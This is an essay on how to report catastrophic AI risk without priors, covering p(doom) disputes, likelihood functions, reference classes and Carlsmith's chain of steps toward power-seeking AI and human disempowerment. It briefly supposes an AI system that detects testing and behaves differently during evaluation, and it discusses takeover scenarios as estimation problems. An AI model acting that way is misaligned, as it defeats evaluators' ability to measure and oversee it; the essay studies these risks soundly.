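# Reporting catastrophic AI risk without priors: likelihood functions and significance tests as alternatives to probabilities

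## Priors, likelihoods and what a risk report can say

When a policymaker asks how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is, experts usually reply with a probability, such as a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. This number, known in the field as a p(doom), rests partly on a prior, the probability the expert gave to the catastrophe before considering the evidence in question. Many people doubt that anyone can justify a prior for an event without precedent. Statisticians can instead report a likelihood function or a significance result, neither of which needs a prior. A likelihood function gives the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. A significance result lists the hypotheses rejected by a test that has a known rate of rejecting true ones.

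Politicians do ask AI companies how likely a catastrophe is. On 5 October 2026 Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to "quantify the risk" of the worst catastrophe AI could cause. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said "I don't know", and added that it made no difference whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, since none of these was acceptable. Menin called the reply "flippant at best" (Izaguirre, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). Former employees of the companies were more willing to give estimates. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", and Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control (Gioino, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, 2026). A month earlier,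 a researcher still at Anthropic had put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, 2026). In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts defining the harms and the acceptable risks first in its list of gaps in AI regulation.

Numbers like these are hard to compare. Turner and the Anthropic researcher may read the evidence differently, or they may read it the same way but have started from different priors, and we can't tell which from "one in three" and "more than 10%". Separating a person's prior from their reading of the evidence takes a few definitions and one rule, which are easiest to see on a much smaller problem.

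### An example: 300 trials without a failure

Suppose that an AI system goes through 300 trials without a failure, such as a harmful answer to a test question. Let θ (theta) be the system's unknown chance of failing on any one use. A hypothesis is a claim about θ, for instance that θ is 1%. A statistical model is the set of assumptions used to calculate the probability of each possible result under each hypothesis. Here the model assumes that every trial has the same chance θ of failure and that the outcome of one trial doesn't affect another. The probability of no failures in 300 trials is therefore (1 − θ)^300.

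Real safety tests often resemble this example, but they may not meet its assumptions that the trials are independent and a fair sample of the system's uses. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examined tests in which people try to provoke harmful outputs from an AI system, and pointed out that testers can get a different failure rate from the same system by changing the prompts or the scoring rule. The trials may also not be independent. If a system detects that it is being tested and adopts one policy for the whole session, the 300 trials share a single cause, and together they can provide no more information than that one policy reveals.

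The number θ describes randomness in the world, namely how often the system would fail over a long run of uses. A probability that someone gives to a hypothesis about θ describes that person's ignorance of θ's value, which is fixed.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Before the trials, a person gives a hypothesis H a prior probability, P(H). The likelihood of H is the probability that H gave to the evidence E that in fact came in, P(E | H), where the bar reads "given". The posterior, P(H | E), is the probability of H after the evidence. Bayes' rule connects them:

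P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The awkward term is P(E), the probability of the evidence averaged over every possible hypothesis, including those nobody has thought of. Titelbaum (2022), in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, takes general relativity as an example. The theory yields predictions, but it is unclear what results to expect if the theory is false, because "false" covers every rival theory at once. With two specific hypotheses the difficulty goes away. Write the rule once for each, divide one line by the other, and P(E) cancels:

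P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose H₁ is a failure chance of θ = 0.1% per trial and H₂ is θ = 1%. A system would get through 300 trials without failure about 74% of the time under H₁ (0.999^300) and about 4.9% of the time under H₂ (0.99^300), so the likelihood ratio is about 15 in favour of H₁. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally probable beforehand should now hold odds of 15 to 1 for H₁, or a probability of 94% if these are the only two possibilities. Someone who started at 100 to 1 for H₂ should now hold odds of 15 to 100 for H₁, or about 13%. Their odds still differ by a factor of 100, but both accept the same likelihood ratio.

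Kaur shows that for a fixed number of trials, a clean result becomes weaker evidence as the harm becomes rarer, so that shared factor changes people's beliefs less. Suppose the question is again whether one system is safer than another, but the failure rates compared are θ = 0.05% and θ = 0.1%. The same 300 clean trials then give a likelihood ratio of only 1.16, and the posterior barely differs from the prior.

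### What the prior contributes

θ could be any value between 0 and 1, not just one of two, so a prior for it should be a curve, high over the values that seem plausible and low over the rest. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses a family of curves called beta distributions for data of this kind, where the event of interest could happen but has not happened yet. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b), and its height at θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1). One can think of it as the opinion of somebody who has already seen a failures in a + b trials.

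By Bayes' rule, n clean trials multiply the prior curve by (1 − θ)^n. The result is Beta(a, b + n), another member of the family, and its mean is

a / (a + b + n)

This posterior mean is also the probability that the person should give to a failure on the very next use.

Statisticians commonly use two priors from this family to express ignorance. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all values of θ alike. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight near 0 and near 1. Jeffreys's method for constructing priors is attractive because it leads to the same conclusions whether one measures the risk as a probability, as odds or on some other scale. With 0 failures in 300 trials, the uniform prior gives a posterior mean of 1/302, about 0.33%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/301, about 0.17%. Over a million uses, those means correspond to roughly 3,300 and 1,700 expected failures. Both calculations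 use the same trials and the same statistical model, so the factor of two comes entirely from the choice of prior, even though both priors are meant to assume as little as possible.

Longer testing does not remove this disagreement. For n clean trials, the ratio of the two estimates is 2(n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 1.99 at 300 trials and approaches 2 as n grows. Both estimates shrink towards zero, but one stays about twice the other. The gap is this large because no failures were observed. If the system had failed 30 times in 300, the two posterior means would be 10.3% and 10.1%, and the choice of prior would matter little. Kerman reports a more general result in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*: distortions from the conventional "noninformative" priors persist at every sample size and are largest when the observed events are few.

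Bayesians, who hold that a person's probabilities should follow Bayes' rule, commonly defend priors with theorems showing that people with different priors come to agree as evidence accumulates. Titelbaum sets out these theorems and their limits, mainly that they describe only the long run. After any finite amount of evidence, a person can still reach any posterior they like, by choosing a suitable prior, for a hypothesis that the evidence has neither proved nor refuted. The two analysts of the 300 trials do converge in the theorems' sense, since the gap between 0.33% and 0.17% is small and keeps shrinking. But the first probability is still about twice the second, so if one failure would be a disaster, the expected harm is also about twice as large.

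Less ignorant priors spread the answers further. The table applies the formula for the posterior mean to the same 300 clean trials.

| Prior for θ | Mean before the trials | Mean after 0 failures in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(5, 95), like having seen 5 failures in 100 trials | 5% | 1.25% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.33% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.17% |
| Beta(1, 999), like having seen 1 failure in 1,000 trials | 0.1% | 0.077% |
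| Beta(0.01, 0.01), nearly all weight close to 0 or 1 | 50% | 0.003% |

The last row reflects the view of some statisticians that the true expression of ignorance is the prior approached as a and b shrink together towards zero. Shrinking them can bring the estimate after a clean record as close to zero as one likes. Winkler and colleagues concluded that nobody can call the analysis objective when different schools' "noninformative" priors disagree this much.

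Winkler and colleagues advised analysts to keep using priors but to choose better ones. In their hypothetical example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent, a substance given before an X-ray, and none has a serious reaction. The old agent caused such reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A doctor who expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and is 95% sure that it is less than five times as risky, ends up with a posterior mean of 0.022%. With a uniform prior, the same data give 0.59%, about 27 times as much. Winkler and colleagues consider the uniform prior unreasonable here because it assigns a 50% probability to the agent harming more than half of patients, which no doctor believes. The doctor's prior is based on a measured reaction rate for a closely related substance.

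### Royall's three questions

In 1997 the statistician Richard Royall proposed to sort out such quarrels by asking what each side wants to know. Tokhadze (2022), in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, restates his three questions roughly as follows:

1. What does the evidence support?
2. What should I believe, now that I have this evidence?
3. What should I do?

Stating the evidence takes less information than forming a belief, which takes less than deciding what to do. Tokhadze imagines a patient, Eve, who tests positive for a skin disease. The test is positive for 95% of people who have the disease and 5% of people who do not, so the likelihood ratio is 19, and the result is strong evidence for disease over no disease. A doctor can report that much without knowing how common the disease is, but what Eve should believe depends on it. If only 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, her odds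 of having it after the test are 19 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.2%, and she is almost certainly healthy. Whether to treat her also depends on what the treatment does. The doctor can reasonably prescribe a harmless drug without knowing the exact prior, but should be nearly certain that Eve has the disease before prescribing one that injures healthy people.

The 300 trials favour a failure chance θ of 0.1% over one of 1% by 15 to 1, and the likelihood function (1 − θ)^300 gives the same comparison for any other pair of values. A significance test at the 5% level rejects every θ of 1% or more. Anyone who accepts the statistical model can check both results, but neither is a probability that the system is safe. A regulator deciding whether to allow the system's release would also want to know how much harm a failure or a delay would cause.

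At the hearing in New York, Menin's request was closest to the question about belief, but Dwyer answered the one about action. That is somewhat reasonable, because if any chance of 1% or more is unacceptable, a city council does not have to choose between 1% and 20%. But the answer depends on the chance not being one in a billion, and that premise needs either a prior or evidence strong enough to support it without one.

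People disagree about which of the three questions a report can answer without a prior. As Titelbaum observes, Bayesians can answer all of them: they use the posterior for belief, the posterior and the stakes for action, and the change from prior to posterior for evidence. But they need a prior to do so. Likelihoodists, who measure evidence by likelihoods alone, have mostly followed Royall in claiming to answer only the question about evidence. Tokhadze quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober's advice to "change the subject" when nobody can defend the priors empirically, which means asking what the evidence supports instead of what to believe. Tokhadze finds this too modest and argues that likelihoods can guide at least comparative beliefs, of the form "A is more probable than B". Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, two founders of the theory of significance tests, addressed the question about action.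 They wanted rules for acting on data that would seldom result in errors, whatever anyone believed beforehand.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who defends significance tests, doubts that the questions can be separated so neatly. She wrote in *Breaking the (Royall) Law! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) that Royall's proposal sounds sensible "at first" and only "appears to settle" the disagreements in statistics.

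## Whether a prior for AI catastrophe can be justified

The doctor in Winkler and colleagues' example based a prior for the new contrast agent on the record of the old one. No technology has ended humanity, so a prior for AI catastrophe needs another source. Many people doubt that one exists, and their doubts led to a public dispute in September 2026.

### The quarrel over p(doom)

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade above 10%. He gave the figure in support of Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post had accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, researchers can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The public heard it more as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a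 one-in-ten chance of disaster.

Several writers have objected to putting a number on the probability of AI catastrophe. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, wrote that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one, yet most people who hear "10%" from a senior researcher assume it is an expert estimate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complained that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asked what a sensible estimate would look like. The psychologist Philip Tetlock held pundits accountable by having them forecast measurable outcomes with deadlines, but this method is little use for a forecast of human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability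 is making "a wild guess" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, shared the fear but gave no percentage. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That wording avoids false precision, but a reader can't tell whether it means 1% or 50%.

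Systematic surveys also give scattered answers. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question from the audience of an event at Harvard, though they had chosen to attend a talk on the subject. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that language models given the researchers' exact question produced an estimate of 10%.

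The Forecasting Research Institute asks about a more measurable outcome, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that an expert panel gave this a 2% chance by 2050, while four leading AI models gave it a median of 6%. The experts' figure is 1% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 5% if it is rapid, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

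Estimates vary partly because people are answering different questions. Sources can also describe the same person's estimate differently. Axios reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", while the Forecasting Research Institute cites his 25% as a chance of human extinction. But people also disagree about the same question, and the critics think nothing could settle who is right.

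### The argument that no prior is justified

One can set out the critics' case as follows.

1. Only three things can justify a prior: the frequency of similar events, a well-tested theory, or a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them.
2. No record of similar events supplies a frequency for AI catastrophe.
3. No well-tested theory predicts its probability.
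4. The principle of indifference gives no single answer for it.
5. Therefore nothing can justify a prior for AI catastrophe.

Much of this comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, though the discussion of indifference comes from an older debate in the philosophy of probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic: past observations, deduction from a model of the world, and the forecaster's own judgement. They think all three fail for AI. They object to governments using the forecasts to justify restrictions, such as a ban on the open release of AI models, because a government owes the people it restricts an explanation, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't provide one. They don't object to people forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to companies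 using the forecasts privately.

### Frequencies

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from how often similar drivers have had accidents. These drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the frequency. Choosing a class always takes judgement, but for car accidents the choice may change the estimate by only about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the choice matters far more for AI extinction, even compared with unusual political events such as the collapse of the Soviet Union. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

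In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to justify a prior using six reference classes for the arrival of AI that is generally more capable than humans. For each class, he estimated how often something like extinction or a serious failure happens, what share of the available resources the newcomer takes over, or both. The table gives his ranges for a fifty-year period, with weighted means in brackets.

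| Reference class | Extinction or serious failure | Share of resources, or chance of transforming society |
|---|---|---|
| A far more intelligent species appears | 0–67% of other species die out (6.7%) | Near 0–50% (6.0%) |
| Known threats of human extinction | 0–0.056% (0.005%) | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | 4.7–50% (20%) |
| Earlier inventions | 0.61–6.3% (3.9%) | 1.3–18% (14%) |
| AI systems so far | 0–0.10% (0.07%) | 34–69% (30.5%) |
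| Defective products | Near 0–58.5% (2.3%) | – |

Depending on how he combined the classes, the prior for human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with means from about 0.03% to 4%. The prior for AI controlling the resources humans now control was much higher, between 5% and 60%. He calls the work rough, and at least one entry must be wrong, because the mean for AI systems to date, 30.5%, is below the range it is meant to summarise.

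The row for earlier inventions has a deeper problem, because no invention has yet caused human extinction. The observed frequency is therefore zero, and Freitas-Groff needs a prior to turn it into a risk. He uses the Jeffreys prior, which gives his lowest figure, 0.61% (0.5/82), after 81 threatening inventions without an extinction. The uniform prior would give 1.2% (1/83). The reference class can therefore supply a prior only after someone has chosen another prior. Freitas-Groff also reports a figure that doesn't require one. If each threatening invention had a 5.53% chance of ending humanity, the probability of 81 in a row without an extinction would have been less than 1%.

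Critics call such exercises "reference-class tennis", because each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. Someone very worried about AI, for example, will probably rely on what humans did to other animals. This is useful, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the comparisons are uninformative seems too strong. But moving from known threats of extinction to the arrival of a new species raises the mean from 0.005% to 6.7%, more than a thousandfold, and we have no frequency for deciding which of the two classes to use.

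### Theory

Scientists have a good theory of how often asteroids hit Earth. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls with their energy, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the resulting probability of extinction because an asteroid strike is a purely physical process. What happens with AI, by contrast, depends on inventions and governments.

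The most detailed substitute for a theory is a chain of conditional probabilities by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He split the catastrophe into six steps, all of which must happen by 2070:

1. It becomes feasible to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make plans and understand the world well enough to carry them out.
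2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power against their designers' intentions than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently.
6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future.

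Each step gets a probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened, and the probability of the whole chain is their product. With Carlsmith's original figures it is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He called the 5% unstable, gave a range of 0.1% to 40% around it, and about a year later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

Other people then gave their own estimates for the same six steps. The table shows some of these, including estimates from a group of superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting political and economic events.

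| | Feasible | Incentives | Hard to align | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
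| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The highest and lowest overall figures differ by a factor of more than three million, but the chain shows where the disagreement lies. David Thorstad, a philosopher, thought capable systems were more likely by 2070 than Carlsmith did, and nearly agreed with him that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Most of the gap between them comes from the difficulty of alignment (a factor of 400) and disempowerment (a factor of 80), neither of which has an observed frequency.

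A person's overall estimate can also differ from the product of the probabilities they give each step. Daniel Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' numbers multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%, though these are medians, which needn't multiply exactly. One possible reason for the gaps is that a long chain tends to produce a low number. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and a cautious person who hesitates to go much above 80% on any step will end up near that figure even if the catastrophe is nearly certain. A chain can also leave out other routes to the same disaster. Nate Soares, an AI researcher who found 5% "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thinks the argument should instead treat humanity's survival as the outcome that requires many things to go right.

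Engineers use similar chains for nuclear reactors, but they can often measure a part's failure rate. For AI, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that the scenarios have become more sophisticated, while methods for assigning them probabilities remain limited.

The same problem affects estimates of other existential risks. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. They judged the methods by their rigour, their handling of uncertainty, how easily small research groups could apply them, and their usefulness for policy. No method was best on every criterion. In one case, two estimates of the risk that experiments on influenza viruses would start a pandemic used the same two-step model, compared with six steps in Carlsmith's. Both multiplied the chance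 of a laboratory infection by the chance that safety measures would then fail, yet their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

Beard and colleagues also found that researchers keep citing estimates from poor applications of these methods when sounder ones exist. For instance, one widely cited estimate for supervolcanoes is higher than most others, and many volcanologists consider it pessimistic. Beard and colleagues still saw a need for estimates, because somebody has to decide which hazards to fund. They recommended wider use of structured ways to question experts, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see the group's answers and revise their own. These methods make better use of what experts know, but they can't supply a tested theory if no expert has one.

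### Indifference

Suppose that we know nothing about the risk, so we divide the future into possible outcomes and give each the same probability. The probability of catastrophe then depends on how we divide the future, even though dividing it differently teaches us nothing about AI. If the outcomes are "AI causes a catastrophe" and "AI doesn't", the probability is 1/2. If they are "AI never surpasses humans", "AI surpasses humans and stays under control" and "AI surpasses humans and causes a catastrophe", it is 1/3. If they are "people cause a catastrophe by misusing AI", "AI causes a catastrophe by escaping control" and "no catastrophe", it is 2/3.

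The same thing happens with a continuous scale. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is the same unknown r in every year of the coming century. If we treat all values of the chance for the whole century as equally likely, its average is 50%. If we instead treat all values of r as equally likely, the chance for the century is 1 − (1 − r)^100, which averages 1 − 1/101, or 99%. The Jeffreys prior doesn't depend on the scale, but it does depend on what we count as a single trial, giving 50% if the trial is a century and 94% if it is a year.

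The principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability, works well for dice because the faces are physically alike, but there seems to be no similar symmetry among futures with AI. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* traces the problem to how people describe the event. It cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that every interpretation of probability faces the reference class problem, including the view that probabilities are personal opinions. We can classify human extinction caused by AI as a new technology going wrong or as a catastrophe for a species, and each classification suggests a different probability.

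People have nonetheless used indifference to estimate the risk of extinction. Those who make the doomsday argument treat their own place in human history as a random draw, so they would be surprised to find themselves among the earliest few percent of humans. Beard and colleagues report that some versions give a less than 2.5% chance of extinction within 5,100 years and others a 20% chance within a century. They rate such arguments very low on everything except ease of use, but still see a role for them in suggesting priors where evidence is sparse.

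### How Bayesians reply

The premises about frequencies, theory and indifference hold up fairly well. Reference classes and chains of steps give some guidance, but they leave a range of probabilities far too wide to justify calling any one number correct. Bayesians who defend priors for AI can accept this, because most of them reject the first premise, that a prior needs that kind of backing.

One reply is that nobody can avoid having a prior, since everyone who acts behaves as if they had one. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a catastrophe that costs 1,000. The precaution saves more than it costs on average if the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.1%. A government that cares only about average costs and turns it down is acting as if the chance were lower, even if no official has stated a probability. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage proved more generally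 that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms of consistency, one can describe all their choices as maximising expected value under some probabilities.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he doesn't know how worried to be, but he has agreed to advise a new institute for AI safety. He repeats the argument that if mathematicians can lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This calculation requires a probability for how much the mathematicians will help, though not the chance of extinction itself, and there is no record from which to estimate either one.

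Even if this reply is right, the prior may have no support in the evidence. Under Savage's theorem, a consistent person acts as if they had some probabilities, but those probabilities need not be reasonable. A person could satisfy the theorem with a p(doom) of 0.001% or 99%. A single choice also reveals very little. The government's refusal implies only that it puts the chance below 0.1%, and doesn't imply even that if it had another reason to refuse, such as a doubt that the precaution would work. The Cosmos Institute adds that governments pay for pandemic preparedness without first agreeing on a probability for the next pandemic.

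Another reply is that a subjective prior is better stated openly, so that others can criticise it. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) treats such a probability as a statement about the assessor's beliefs, and suggests clarifying it by comparison with familiar events such as dice rolls. If someone only calls the danger "significant", critics have little to dispute. Because Carlsmith gave numbers, Thorstad could say that he accepted one step and thought another 400 times less likely than Carlsmith did. Critics can also point out when someone's probabilities contradict each other, or when someone has forgotten that a later step assumes the earlier ones.

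Criticising people's priors may not bring them to agree. Someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 50% and someone who puts it at 95% can both be consistent. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, participants spent months trying to convince one another, and few changed their minds. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. In another study, the gap between concerned and sceptical participants was even wider, at 20% against 0.12%.

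We also can't simply trust whoever has the best record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, and the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, which greatly exaggerates very rare dangers. Forecasters often compare records with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Each forecaster would need to make about a trillion forecasts before this score had a 95% chance of ranking the truthful one higher. The number is so large partly because the two forecast different events, so luck affects their scores far more than the difference in their accuracy does. If they forecast the same events, tens of thousands would be enough, but that is still far more than most people ever make. Skill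 at forecasting elections also may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

The remaining reply is to use a set of priors instead of a single number. Under this approach, called imprecise probability, a person includes every prior that seems defensible and updates each by Bayes' rule. Suppose the set is Carlsmith's range of 0.1% to 40%, and evidence arrives with a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of catastrophe. The lowest prior rises to about 1% and the highest to about 87%, and the person reports the whole interval. Evidence theory also produces a lower and an upper number, called Belief and Plausibility, but combines evidence by a different rule.

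A set of priors sometimes settles a decision. A common rule is to prefer one action to another only if it does better on average under every prior in the set. Before the new evidence, every prior favours a precaution that costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 10,000, since it is worth taking whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 0.01%. If the precaution would prevent a loss of only 100, the chance has to be above 1%, and only some of the priors favour it. Defenders of imprecise probability think the person should then decide on other grounds, such as a duty not to impose risks on others, instead of inventing a best guess.

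This reply concedes most to the critics, since it accepts that the evidence doesn't support any one prior. The limits of the set are also hard to justify. Two vague limits are probably less arbitrary than one sharp number, but somebody still has to choose them and explain why the set stops at 40% and not at 45%. Making the set as wide as possible doesn't help. If it contains every prior strictly between 0 and 1, then updating on the evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, or any other finite ratio above zero, again gives every probability strictly between 0 and 1. A person who refused to rule out any prior would therefore report the same interval however much of this evidence they collected.

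## Likelihood functions as reports of evidence

Someone who can't justify any prior can still publish a likelihood ratio and leave the priors to their readers. With more than two hypotheses, they would publish the whole likelihood function.

### The curve for 300 clean trials

For the AI system with 300 clean trials, the likelihood function is (1 − θ)^300, where θ is the failure chance. It peaks at 1 when θ = 0, since a system that never fails is certain to have a clean record. As θ increases, the function falls steeply and then flattens out just above zero. The relative likelihood of a value of θ is its likelihood divided by the maximum likelihood. Because the maximum here is 1, the likelihood and the relative likelihood are equal.

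| Failure chance θ | Relative likelihood after 0 failures in 300 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.74 |
| 0.23% | 1/2 |
| 0.5% | 0.22 |
| 0.69% | 1/8 |
| 1% | 0.049 |
| 1.15% | 1/32 |
| 2% | 0.002 |

Royall suggested calling a likelihood ratio of 8 fairly strong evidence and a ratio of 32 strong evidence. For comparison, three heads in a row favour a two-headed coin over a fair one by 8 to 1, and five heads by 32 to 1. After 300 trials without a failure, the likelihood curve falls to 1/8 at θ = 1 − (1/8)^(1/300), about 0.7%, and to 1/32 at about 1.15%. So the trials are strong evidence for a system that never fails over any system that fails more than 1.15% of the time. The thresholds are conventions, like the 5% significance level, and a ratio of 7.9 is practically the same evidence as 8.1.

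The peak at zero doesn't mean that the system is probably perfect. Mayo, in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019), quotes an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who formulated the law of likelihood in 1965 and later gave it up. Suppose that enemy tanks have serial numbers starting at 1, and we capture number 2176. The best-supported hypothesis is that the enemy made exactly 2,176 tanks, because we would have been less likely to capture this tank if there were more of them. Similarly, a single clean trial makes θ = 0 the best-supported failure chance. Even after 300 clean trials, its likelihood is only 1.35 times that of θ = 0.1%.

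A likelihood has no meaning on its own. A fair coin has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing any particular sequence of 20 tosses, so a tiny likelihood alone can't be evidence that the coin is unfair. Likelihoods also aren't probabilities of hypotheses, and they needn't add up to 1. The figure of 0.74 for θ = 0.1% doesn't mean there is a 74% chance that θ is 0.1%.

Even a likelihood ratio can mislead if the report leaves out a better hypothesis. Suppose a coin lands heads 300 times in 500 tosses. The result favours a fair coin over one that lands heads 75% of the time by about 24 million to 1, but it favours a coin that lands heads 60% of the time over the fair one by about 24,000 to 1. Reported alone, the first ratio would look like overwhelming evidence that the coin is fair. This is a good reason to publish the whole likelihood curve instead of one ratio.

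### The law of likelihood and the likelihood principle

Treating these ratios as measures of evidence relies on the law of likelihood, which people often confuse with the likelihood principle. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020), in *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism and the Likelihood Principle*, distinguish three claims, the first two of which are versions of the law:

- The weak law of likelihood: evidence E favours θ₁ over θ₂ if and only if P(E | θ₁) is greater than P(E | θ₂).
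- The strong law of likelihood: the ratio P(E | θ₁) / P(E | θ₂) measures how strongly E favours θ₁ over θ₂.
- The likelihood principle: if E is the outcome of one experiment and F the outcome of another, and P(E | θ) = c × P(F | θ) for every θ, with the same positive constant c throughout, then E and F are equivalent as evidence about θ.

An example of theirs, slightly relabelled, shows the difference. Outcomes A and B belong to one experiment and D to another.

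| Outcome | Probability under θ₁ | Probability under θ₂ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.423 | 0.039 | 10.8 |
| B | 0.564 | 0.052 | 10.8 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.01 | 12 |

The likelihood principle treats A and B as equivalent evidence, because A is three-quarters as probable as B under both hypotheses. It doesn't determine which hypothesis they favour. The weak law implies that all three outcomes favour θ₁, and the strong law implies that D favours it slightly more than A or B does. A likelihood report needs the strong law because readers want to know how strongly the evidence favours a hypothesis. Both laws apply only to specific hypotheses, because a composite one, such as "AI will cause a catastrophe somehow", doesn't give the evidence a single probability.

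Bayesians accept the likelihood principle because the constant c cancels in Bayes' rule. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf show that two outcomes satisfy the principle's condition exactly when, for every prior, both outcomes produce the same posterior.

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum gave non-Bayesians an argument for the likelihood principle by deriving it from two ideas that many of them already accepted. Roughly, these were that a summary of the data is enough if it keeps everything relevant to θ, and that one should judge data by the experiment actually performed. Mayo has challenged the proof, and the statistician Philip Dawid has replied that the second idea she used was not Birnbaum's. *Strong Likelihood Principle* (2026) argues that the disputed principle has very little content, because if one defines likelihood as a function of whole probability distributions, with θ as a mere label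 for them, the principle has no distinctive consequences for comparing different experiments.

### The case for publishing likelihoods

The AI researchers Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky have proposed that scientific papers report likelihood functions instead of p-values. They made the case on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and other technical subjects. They hoped this would help with the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed to hold up when other scientists repeated the experiments.

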